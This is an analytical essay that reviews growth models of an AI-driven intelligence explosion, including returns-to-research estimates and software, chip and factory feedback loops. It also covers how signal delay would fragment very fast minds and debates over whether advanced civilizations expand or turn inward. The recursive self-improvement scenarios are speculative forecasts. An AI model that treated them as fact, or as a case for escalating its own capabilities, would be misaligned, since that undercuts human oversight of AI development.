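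Solomonoff also named the weakest part of the model, the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Prices had fallen only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He admitted that he had only faith that new technologies would be discovered to continue the trend.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later left out the budget as well. In the models Sandberg describes, X stands for the world's knowledge, and computers run at speed V = e^X. People working alone add knowledge at a constant rate, dX/dt = 1, so V grows exponentially. If computers do all the research, dX/dt = V, so dV/dt = V², whose solution is a hyperbola. When both work together, dX/dt = 1 + V, and growth looks exponential for a long time before it turns into a singularity. By the time computers contribute as much as people do, the singularity is one ordinary doubling time away.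 Moravec thought V = e^X was far too optimistic, but he found that several weaker links between knowledge and speed also gave a singularity.

### The threshold at r = 1

In both Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, research never gets harder. A community of constant size improves computers by the same percentage every year, for ever. Charles Jones, the economist who doubted Kremer's research step, dropped this assumption in 1995. In the form that Ord uses, his equation is

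dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is again the quantity that grows, here technology. L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and λ measures how much of their effort is left after duplication. At λ = 1 none is lost, and at lower values doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (Kremer's φ is 1 − β). If L stays constant and β is above 0, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory because lasting exponential growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and that growth comes from outside the research equation.

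AI could provide it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of hardware can do, and let AI systems do all the research. The number of researchers is then hardware times efficiency, L = HA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δH^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With H fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Efficiency reaches a finite-time singularity if λ is greater than β.

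Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, but ideas are also harder to find, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as many researchers to keep the same percentage growth. If r is 2, it takes only 1.4 times as many, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as many, so growth slows down. At the threshold, r = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

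Although r and p both have their threshold at 1, they are different numbers, related by p − 1 = β(r − 1). Solomonoff and Moravec in effect set β to 0, which makes r infinite, while p is only 2. Whether growth accelerates depends on r alone, but how soon it becomes extreme depends on p. (Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for p.)

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research, which happen to make r and p both about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The same equation puts the singularity only two months later, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that far.

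A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β must be 0.72 and p only 1.28. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17, so r alone is not enough to work out a timetable.

The equation also treats efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", in which the same kind of researcher becomes ever more numerous. He considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, Good's original argument describes a stronger feedback loop than the equation does, but nobody knows how to quantify it.

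### Estimates for AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply the threshold to AI itself. They imagine AI systems that can do all of AI research, from choosing a question to testing the answer. A company could run far more of these systems than it has human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Progress would therefore jump at the moment of automation whatever the value of r, but whether it then kept accelerating would depend on r.

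To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of computer science with how fast the number of researchers in those areas had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which implies an r above 1, but estimates vary widely. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that the research group Epoch AI found values from 0.8 to 3.5 in different fields, while Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

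That central figure depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started from computer vision, where efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They doubled this figure because greater efficiency also lets developers train more capable systems. Further adjustments, including one for the fixed supply of hardware, brought it down to 1.2. Each of these steps changed the figure by more than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

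Newer estimates have not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three fields, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill, who report these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data are shakier than most people in the debate realise. Another problem is that the estimates track the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one.

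In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden go on to ask how much progress an explosion would bring. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able ones that think 30 times as fast, while the amount of hardware stays the same. Software progress at once becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. From then on it speeds up or slows down according to r, which falls as software approaches its limits. After many simulations with different values, they put the odds as follows:

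| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT.

The odds for one year depend on the assumed initial speed-up more than on feedback. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing power, so software alone has to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress. An initial speed-up of six or more would achieve that within a year even if progress never accelerated again. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, which gives it a 60% chance of being at least 6 and a 17% chance of being at least 20,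 the figure needed for ten years' worth. The one-year results would therefore be almost the same if r were exactly 1. Part of the evidence for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden advise against trusting the exact numbers.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

An intelligence explosion could still happen even if r for software were below 1, because AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the kind of research that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do, and the better chips then run more and better AI. In the chip-production loop, robots build and operate the chip factories and the mines and transport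 that supply them.

The loops differ in generation time (how long one trip round the loop takes) and in how likely each is to sustain accelerating progress by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains the odds, which don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible gain in effective computing power |
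|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model (about 3 months) | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | fitting out factories and making a new stock of chips (many months) | about 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | building new factories (years) | about 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop has the best odds because copying a factory does not require new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so each doubling of input already gives one doubling of output. Any improvement in the robots pushes that ratio above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Chip technology also has a strong record. Each doubling of research spending has coincided with about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, although that spending paid for equipment as well as researchers.

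Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in the order of the table, because software research happens entirely on computers, while robotics has progressed slowly. They therefore describe three types of explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% with the first two loops and 90% with all three.

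On these estimates, the more likely kinds of explosion would start more slowly. In one scenario that the three find fairly plausible, neither software nor chip research is enough to speed up AI progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated factories gradually accelerate it. In another, software rapidly improves a thousandfold and then stalls, and the hardware loops drive later progress. In a third, faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and helps to shorten the delays in the other two loops. Good's argument doesn't distinguish between these cases, but in the first two, very superhuman AI would arrive only after a long industrial expansion.

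Money can create another feedback loop, as in Solomonoff's model, where a budget pays for researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several fields of research help one another and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so no single field has to pass the threshold alone. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

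## How faster thinking makes distance matter more

None of these models accounts for distance, which hardly matters at the speeds they assume. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.2 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back. An AI researcher who thinks 30 times as fast as a person, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, would experience that delay as six seconds. In his 2011 essay, Jacob Cannell considered minds that think a million or a billion times as fast as people. He argued that the Earth would seem too large to them for a single civilization to hold together on it.

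### The delay ratio from couriers to the internet

Cannell's argument depends on the delay ratio, the time a message takes to arrive divided by the duration of one elementary step of thought. He sets this step at a millisecond for the human brain, roughly the shortest interval between two firings of a neuron. If a courier needs a month to cross a continent, the ratio is about 2.6 billion. On today's internet, where a message takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to cross the world, the ratio is 200 to 300.

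When the ratio is high, people come up with new words, customs and beliefs much faster than they can pass them on to distant groups, so cultures drift apart. Cannell's example is the Indo-European languages, which grew out of a single ancestor over five or six thousand years. When the ratio is low, ideas spread before groups become very different. Cannell thinks cultures are now converging, though he admits this is hard to measure.

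Most of the fall in the ratio came late. Horses shortened journeys and the printing press let one writer reach many readers, but in 1860 the Pony Express, which Americans considered fast, still took about ten days to carry a letter from Missouri to California, a ratio of nearly a billion. The telegraph and its successors have since cut the ratio by a factor of about four million.

History supports the general argument better than it supports any particular threshold. Nobody has an idea in a millisecond, and languages change over generations, so the ratio alone can't show at what point a society will split. Keith Henson, a campaigner for space settlement, asks in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* how much delay a society can tolerate. He thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, but he is unsure how far that example applies to much faster minds.

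### A million and a billion times human speed

Faster thinking shortens the time each step of thought takes but not the time a message takes to travel, so the delay ratio rises in proportion to thinking speed. To get a speedup of a million, Cannell assumes that a brain-like chip needs about a thousand clock cycles to do one second's worth of human thinking and runs at a billion cycles a second. For a speedup of a billion, he assumes that it needs 100 cycles and runs at 100 billion cycles a second.

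The table takes 0.2 seconds as the time for a reply from the far side of the Earth.

| Speed of thought | Clock time for one subjective year | Distance light covers in a subjective second | Subjective wait for the reply | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 year | 300,000 km | 0.2 seconds | 200 |
| 30 times | 12 days | 10,000 km | 6 seconds | 6,000 |
| 1,000 times | 9 hours | 300 km | 3.3 minutes | 200,000 |
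| 1 million times | 32 seconds | 300 m | 2.3 days | 200 million |
| 1 billion times | 0.03 seconds | 30 cm | 6.3 years | 200 billion |

Several of Cannell's figures are wrong. He says that light travels 300 centimetres per subjective second for a mind running at a billion times human speed, but the correct distance is 30 centimetres. He also gives 3 centimetres as the distance light travels in one cycle at 100 gigahertz, when it is 3 millimetres. These errors affect his conclusion that a mind that fast would have to fit into a desktop computer. A signal would take about a subjective second to cross a box of that size, so a mind that works as a unit would have to be much smaller. Another error exaggerates how isolated such a mind would be. Cannell says that sending a copy of a mind (10¹⁴ bytes) through all the transatlantic cables of 2011 would take hundreds of thousands of subjective years.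 At the capacity he gives, it would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years.

*Henson On Ems* quotes a passage in which Henson estimates how many fast minds could be close enough together to hold a conversation. He allows two subjective seconds for a signal to go out and back, so minds running a million times as fast as people can be at most 300 metres apart. He assumes a single layer with 100 minds per square metre and arrives at 28 million. But that is how many fit in a circle with a radius of 300 metres, where some would be 600 metres apart. If no two may be more than 300 metres apart, about 7 million fit. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the number a hundredfold, so at a billion times human speed only about seven would fit.

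Cannell concludes that a very fast civilization would split into many small local worlds, whose cultures would rise and pass through long histories in what people experience as moments. He considers a world government, or even a single world market, unlikely or impossible at a billion times human speed. (He also expects such civilizations to turn inward instead of spreading into space.)

His case is much weaker at a million times human speed, where the wait for a reply is 2.3 days. California was already part of the United States when the Pony Express took longer than that to carry a message one way. At a billion times human speed, a reply takes about twice as long as Magellan's expedition took to sail round the world, and few institutions have ever had to work with such long delays.

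### Heylighen's opposite forecast

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Francis Heylighen expects communication to bind humanity together. He uses "friction" for whatever wastes matter, energy or information in transit. As technology reduces friction, people's actions affect more and more strangers. The resulting conflicts push societies to develop rules and institutions for settling them.

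Much of this coordination requires no direct contact. An animal that tramples a path through tall grass makes the way easier for the next one, which widens the path. Wikipedia's contributors, most of whom have never met, likewise improve an article by changing what others wrote. Heylighen expects the internet to develop from a passive medium into a "global brain" that guides its users. Humanity and its technology would then form a superorganism, much as single cells once joined to form animals.

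As evidence of falling informational friction, Heylighen estimates that a letter sent by courier carried 0.03 bits per second and that fibre-optic cables carry billions, a roughly 100-billion-fold improvement in 200 years. This is a gain in bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. Latency, the time a message takes to arrive, has improved far less, falling from a month to a fraction of a second, or by a factor of roughly ten million. A courier with a thousand letters has a thousand times the bandwidth of a courier with one, but arrives no sooner. Heylighen sees no clear limit to the reduction of informational friction, but latency has one, because even in a vacuum light takes 0.13 seconds to circle the Earth.

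The two forecasts are therefore compatible if they apply to different minds. People experience messages as almost instantaneous, so Heylighen's integration can continue among them while machines that think a million times faster drift apart. His account of indirect cooperation also weakens Cannell's conclusion for the machines, since someone who improves an encyclopedia article rarely needs an answer within seconds. Delay matters more when two distant editors rework the same text. At a billion times human speed, each would revise for about three subjective years before seeing the other's first change, and merging the versions could take more work than writing them.

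### What speed is worth

People would pay for minds this fast only if the speed were useful. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Speed is valuable when it produces more in the same time or delivers a result before something else happens. The second kind of gain often comes all at once, when the result first arrives in time. An airbag's control unit, for example, has 15 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether a car has crashed. Electronics were already fast enough for airbags to work in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since made the decision more sophisticated.

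Control also fails once delays pass a threshold. A helmsman who reacts too slowly keeps oversteering, so the boat swings from side to side. Sandberg applies the same reasoning to empires. A capital can hold a rebellious province only if its troops arrive before the rebels have dug in or raised an army, so empires let local governors act alone. If events in the provinces speed up but messages do not, rebellions succeed more easily. Any part of the empire that could run faster by itself then has a reason to break away. This explains Cannell's fragmentation better than boredom does, because it applies however patient the rulers are.

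Extra speed is worth buying only while it earns more than it costs. Competitors may buy more than that if the fastest of them takes the whole market. Starting a calculation later can also mean finishing it sooner. One that needs ten years on today's computer will be finished in seven if its owner waits two years for a machine twice as fast.

Fast thinkers must also wait for evidence before they can make a well-founded decision. A camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures per second collects a thousandth as much light in each, and at high enough speeds noise drowns out the image. Motors and other machinery also respond slowly. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier. Sandberg cites this as an example of trading programs misreading news in a market where checking it takes too long. Extreme speed is therefore much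 more useful for work that needs few new facts from outside, such as mathematics, than for running a farm.

Faster thinking also changes who works with whom. The slowest participant sets the pace of an exchange, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with one another rather than wait for people.

### Longer messages, slower minds and patience

Critics of Cannell can accept the arithmetic and still deny that fast minds would be isolated. Fast minds could write long messages, as people who depended on slow post did, and keep local copies of anything they might need from far away. This would take a lot of cable, because a link that carries a gigabyte per second delivers only a kilobyte per subjective second to a mind running a million times as fast as a person. More bandwidth can be bought, but longer messages don't help when each reply depends on the one before. A negotiation with twenty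 rounds between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least four seconds, which is 46 subjective days at a million times human speed and 127 subjective years at a billion.

A fast mind could also pause until the reply arrives, or run more slowly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of emulated human brains, Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. An emulation could change speed by moving to different hardware. Hanson thinks two of them can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. If reaction time is 0.2 seconds at human speed and the signal has to travel both ways, emulations running a thousand times faster must be within about 30 kilometres of each other. Any two on Earth could meet by slowing down to human speed.

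A mind that slows down to talk with distant partners avoids boredom but falls behind its neighbours. During a one-hour meeting at human speed, neighbours who keep running a million times as fast live through 114 years. The mind would have to choose between staying in touch with distant partners and with nearby ones. If everyone slowed down together, nobody would fall behind, but that would require the wide cooperation that Cannell thinks would break down.

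A more serious objection is that a fast mind need not be impatient. Suppose a mind running a million times as fast as a person values a reward 5% less for each year of delay. If it counts subjective years, a reward delayed by one hour of clock time loses more than 99% of its value, but if it counts calendar years, the loss is negligible. Fast hardware doesn't determine which kind of year a mind counts. An AI with a goal for the distant future might not discount at all, and a mind that lives through a million times as many subjective years could plan that much further ahead. When critics raised this, Cannell agreed that patience probably depends more on expected lifetime than on subjective time, and said that his argument did not rest on a link between subjective time and discounting. The part about fragmentation doesn't need that link, because news from far away arrives out of date however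 patient the recipient is.

### Trading networks and AI training

Financial firms already pay heavily to avoid stale news. Futures trade in Chicago and most American shares trade in data centres in New Jersey, about 730 miles away. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, found that a straighter fibre cable and chains of microwave towers cut the one-way delay by 3 milliseconds between April 2010 and August 2012. They put the cost of building these links and running them for five years at more than $500 million. According to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), light takes 3.93 milliseconds to make the trip, and trades in New Jersey now follow price changes in Chicago almost that quickly. The London Review of Books (2019) describes a similar race between London and Frankfurt, in which the same three firms compete.

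Trading supports Cannell's claim that distance matters more to faster decision-makers. It does not show markets splitting apart, because firms spent money to link Chicago and New Jersey more closely. It is also a mild test, because even for a program that reacts in a microsecond, the delay between the two places is only about 4,000 times its reaction time.

Training a large AI model is a closer parallel to running a single mind, because thousands of chips work on the same model and must keep comparing results. Signals in ordinary fibre take about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that if a training system can tolerate only one millisecond of delay, its parts must be within roughly 100 kilometres of one another. Extra bandwidth does not change this limit.

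Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated training across two data centres that exchange results after each layer of the model. Moving the centres 1,000 kilometres apart made training take about 4 times as long on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and about 26 times as long on the H100, which computes roughly three times as fast. Doubling the bandwidth, which they tried in a smaller set-up, made almost no difference. The direction is what Cannell would predict, but the gap between the chips looks too large. If distance adds the same delay for both, a fourfold slowdown on the A100 implies a slowdown of only 10 to 13 times on the H100. (The simulation comes from Corning, a company that makes optical fibre.)

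*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles delay in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Chips that must exchange data constantly stay within one zone of a building. Different buildings train on different portions of the data and combine their corrections to the model while other calculations continue. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings. Fast minds could organise themselves similarly, in close-knit local groups that exchange finished work over longer distances. They would be less isolated than Cannell expects, but much less unified than Heylighen's global brain.

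How far such a system can spread depends on how often its parts need to synchronise. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design for a training run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. The sites combine their results once per batch of data, about every five seconds. The signal spends 24 milliseconds in the fibre, and with enough bandwidth the whole exchange takes less than a quarter of a second. Distance would therefore lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

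On chips a thousand times as fast, the same batch would take 5 milliseconds, and the signal would take almost five times as long. The developers would have to move the sites closer together or use larger batches, so that the sites combine their results less often. But beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, find a similar limit inside a single cluster. Each training step has to wait for the one before, which limits how many steps fit into three months. With current technology, this rules out runs of more than about 10³¹ calculations, 200 times as many as in Epoch AI's plan. Larger batches would raise the limit, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that making them work may be difficult.

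## Whether civilizations turn inward or expand

Cannell expected fast minds to crowd together because of signal delay. The futurist John Smart makes the same forecast, but his reason is that technology keeps letting people do more with fewer resources. He expects this trend to continue until every advanced civilization lives at roughly the density of a black hole. If he is right, that would explain why we see no aliens. But a civilization contains many groups, and any one of them could decide to expand.

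### Smart's transcension hypothesis

Smart calls the trend STEM compression. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which he started, defines it as increasing density and efficiency in the use of space, time, energy and matter. Computer chips are the familiar example, since each generation does more calculation per gram and per joule than the last.

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), Smart argues that the trend carries every sufficiently advanced civilization into "inner space" and finally out of the visible universe. He favors black holes as a destination partly because they are so dense, and partly because time passes so slowly near them that a civilization could wait out billions of years in what feels like moments. Smart speculates that civilizations would meet this way, merge, and compare what each had learned.

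Smart argues by analogy with biology. Evolution is experimental and hard to predict, whereas development reliably takes an embryo through the same stages to an adult. Identical twins, for example, differ in many small ways but develop in the same way overall. Smart thinks the universe contains both kinds of process, so civilizations would differ in culture and history but all reach the same end state. He suggests that universes may reproduce through black holes, in which case selection among universes could have shaped this path, as selection among animals shaped the growth of embryos.

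His evidence is mainly that, as he sees it, the most complex systems have always become more local and more miniaturised. Vidal and Kadian (2026), in *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, give figures that fit this trend. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a human body uses about 2, and modern society about 50. But people also settled every continent while their tools were improving, and their total energy use rose. Compression and expansion have therefore happened together, which is poor evidence that one will replace the other.

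When Smart restated the hypothesis on the website Centauri Dreams, a reader objected that what he called development was only people learning to conform to their culture. Smart replied that old people are more predictable than children in every culture, even those with few social ties. That may be true, but people descend from a long line of organisms that developed successfully, and nobody has observed a similar line of universes, or even a second universe.

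The hypothesis offers an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that the Galaxy is old enough for aliens to have spread through it but nobody has seen any. The astronomer Milan Ćirković writes in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) that the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky both posed the puzzle and gave the first answer of this type, that advanced civilizations turn into something unrecognisable. Smart adds that they would stay silent because a message would make its recipients more like its senders, and civilizations that hope to learn from one another at the end would want to stay different.

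Smart predicts that the radio and television signals leaking from a young civilization should always stop when machine intelligence takes over there. He also predicts that older civilizations should have vanished from an inner ring of the Galaxy, so astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life there than further out. A few brief broadcasts or small engineering works by young civilizations would fit the hypothesis, but an old civilization that kept transmitting would refute it.

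The predictions would be hard to confirm, though, because other causes could produce the same observations. A civilization that switched to cables or died out would also go quiet. As for the inner ring, Ćirković and Bradbury point out in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts make the inner Galaxy more dangerous for life anyway.

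### The Barrow scale and civilizations that eat stars

Astronomers usually rank imaginary civilizations on the Kardashev scale, by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) traces an alternative to the cosmologist John Barrow's 1998 book *Impossibility*. Barrow ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. The philosopher Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, attaches rough lengths to his types:

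| Type | What the civilization can manipulate | Size (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| I | objects of its own size | 1 |
| II | genes | 10⁻⁷ |
| III | molecules | 10⁻⁹ |
| IV | single atoms | 10⁻¹¹ |
| V | atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| VI | elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Omega | space and time themselves | 10⁻³⁵ |

Barrow put humanity at about type IV. Vidal argues that there is more room at scales smaller than ours than at larger ones. The smallest length in the table is 35 powers of ten smaller than a person, while the observable universe is only about 27 powers of ten larger. Working at small scales also avoids the delays that the speed of light causes at large ones.

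Kardashev's dates support Vidal better than this comparison does. If humanity's energy use grew by about 1% a year, it would match the output of a star in the year 5164 and of a galaxy in 7764. But light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no civilization could collect the Galaxy's energy within 2,600 years of harnessing a single star's. A civilization that wants to keep growing exponentially therefore has to become more efficient.

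The Barrow scale itself is weaker evidence that civilizations turn inward. It ranks civilizations by how small the things they can manipulate are, not by where they live, and physicists have needed larger machines to study smaller things, such as the Large Hadron Collider, which is 27 kilometres in circumference. The final step of the scale covers 17 powers of ten, almost as many as all the earlier steps together, and no known technology reaches any part of it.

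Vidal acknowledges that if small black holes are the most useful, the most advanced civilizations will be invisible, which is a difficulty for his own view. He replies that people have become more efficient while using more energy, and his book *The Beginning and the End* (2013) argues that efficiency matters less where energy is plentiful. He therefore suggests looking at X-ray binaries, in which a neutron star or black hole pulls gas from a companion star. Some could be what he calls stellivores, civilizations that feed on a star.

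Vidal and Kadian have calculated the power per kilogram of 179 such compact objects, including white dwarfs. The averages are 0.14 watts for white dwarfs, 0.32 for neutron stars and 0.41 for black holes. These are hundreds or thousands of times the Sun's figure but well below a human body's. The neutron star average depends heavily on two of the thirty objects, which account for 62% of the group's total, and the median is only 0.1. The white dwarf average assumes that the infalling gas undergoes nuclear fusion, and counting only the energy of its fall reduces the average to 0.005.

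Gas that falls onto a very dense object releases a great deal of energy whether or not a civilization is present. Vidal and Kadian list further clues, such as apparent self-regulation, but these would count as evidence only if ordinary astrophysics couldn't explain them. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) describes the idea as challenging but possible to test. One sign would be a binary that throws out gas to propel itself towards another star, in which case the civilization would be compact but would still travel between stars.

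### Cold, compact city-states

Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury use the physics of heat to argue for compact civilizations. A conventional computer at temperature T can use energy E to process at most E/(kT ln 2) bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant. With the same energy, it can therefore process about 110 times as many bits at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of intergalactic space, as at room temperature.

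Starlight keeps the inner Galaxy too warm for the most efficient computing. Far from the centre, the temperature of a large object falls with the square root of distance, so moving four times as far out doubles the computing possible per joule. Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilizations to migrate to the cold rim and stop where matter becomes too scarce. Smart also starts from efficiency but places old civilizations in an inner ring, so the desire for efficiency evidently doesn't determine where a civilization goes. Ćirković and Bradbury admit that their most controversial assumption is that civilizations will want efficiency at all.

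Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which perfects what it has near home. Beyond a certain size, he argues, communication delays and limited bandwidth make a civilization less efficient. It also needs new stars less than people assume, because fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the star's dense remnant could supply at least ten times as much.

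He also appeals to history, citing countless city-states and no more than two dozen empires. He rightly calls this his weakest argument, because an empire can hold more land than hundreds of cities, and many of those city-states ended up inside one.

### Tipler's Omega Point

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler wanted life to expand instead, until it filled the whole universe. In the 1980s and 1990s he borrowed the name "Omega Point" from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin for the last moment of a universe that stops expanding and collapses. His is the only account in which a finite time actually contains unlimited thought.

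If thinking speed follows a hyperbola that diverges at t*, the moment of final collapse, then minds think the same number of thoughts each time the remaining time halves. The total number of thoughts is therefore infinite, and nobody experiences a last moment even though the collapse comes after a finite time.

Faster thought needs more energy. Tipler proposed that life could get it from an uneven collapse of the universe. The collapse would heat radiation more in some directions than in others, and these temperature differences could drive engines. Signals would keep up with faster thought because the distances they travel would shrink. Life would have to steer the collapse to keep every region in contact, so it would first have to spread throughout the universe.

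In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The universe will not collapse into an Omega Point unless whatever drives the acceleration weakens and reverses. Tipler later proposed that life could cancel the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter, but nobody has shown how.

The same discovery damaged Freeman Dyson's plan for endless thought in a universe that expands forever. Dyson wanted minds to think more and more slowly, with long hibernations, so that a finite store of energy would never run out. As Vidal notes, digital minds couldn't do this in an accelerating universe, although Dyson thought analogue ones might. Acceleration also keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so the longer a civilization stays at home, the fewer it can ever get to.

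### Why one expanding group may be enough

Suppose that all but one of the groups in a civilization prefer to stay near their home star. The remaining group sends out machines that copy themselves wherever they land, and its frontier advances at 1% of the speed of light. After 10,000 years, it has reached everything within 100 light-years, a region of more than 10,000 stars. The other groups still want to stay home and live as they did before, but they now hold less than 0.01% of the stars in that region.

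At that speed the machines could cross the Galaxy in ten million years, plus the time they spend building. Ćirković cites an estimate that the typical Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, which would leave plenty of time for the crossing.

Civilizations that expand could also keep compressing their computers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a civilization that does most of its computing at home and sends archives, "seed systems" and probes that take few resources to build to nearby stars. Its settlers could build the same dense computers there. Greater efficiency makes each additional star more valuable to them, which weakens the idea that efficiency replaces expansion.

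Smart replies that sending probes may not be worth the resources, which could have done something useful at home, and Ćirković also doubts that interstellar expansion will ever take few resources. For a civilization that uses all the energy of its star, however, the energy needed looks tiny. A 1,000-tonne probe at 1% of the speed of light carries as much energy as the Sun gives off in 12 billionths of a second. If launching and braking took a million times as much, that would still be only 12 thousandths of a second of the Sun's output. Ćirković and Bradbury themselves argue that a whole civilization could move to the rim with negligible use of energy.

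A long wait makes expansion less attractive, but only to minds that care about waiting. The reply may well explain why most groups stay at home, but it doesn't defeat the selection argument, which requires only one group that values distant stars more or doesn't mind getting nothing back.

Ćirković's deeper reply is that the urge to fill every available space comes from natural selection and should fade once machines replace biological life. But selection acts on anything that copies itself and passes on its differences, and software does that more easily than animals do. Ćirković also discusses Robin Hanson's scenario, in which competing colonists use up the resources of space racing to stay ahead. He considers this outcome so bad that civilizations would commit early to avoiding it. They would have a reason to, but every group would have to keep the commitment.

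Someone would have to enforce a limit on expansion. Ćirković suggests that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. That could work, especially if they acted before the first probes left, but they would have to watch and if necessary fight across interstellar distances, much as an empire would. A single government, or a single mind, could more easily prevent departures from its own star.

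If all civilizations did develop the way Smart claims, that would fully answer the objection, because no group would want to expand for long. He describes civilizations that resist transcension as developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. But even a rare failure can matter if it multiplies. Cancer, which is also a failure of normal development, can start from one cell among trillions.

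A more modest version of his reply is that a preference for staying put could stop expansion without being universal, provided enough settlements in each new generation shared it. If each expanding settlement founds three others on average, and 70% of those turn inward before founding any, it leaves 0.9 successors that go on expanding, so the wave dies out. If only 60% turn inward, it leaves 1.2, and the wave can go on indefinitely. But settlements that kept their founders' desire to expand would found more of the later ones, and machines that copy their goals exactly would be good at preserving that desire.

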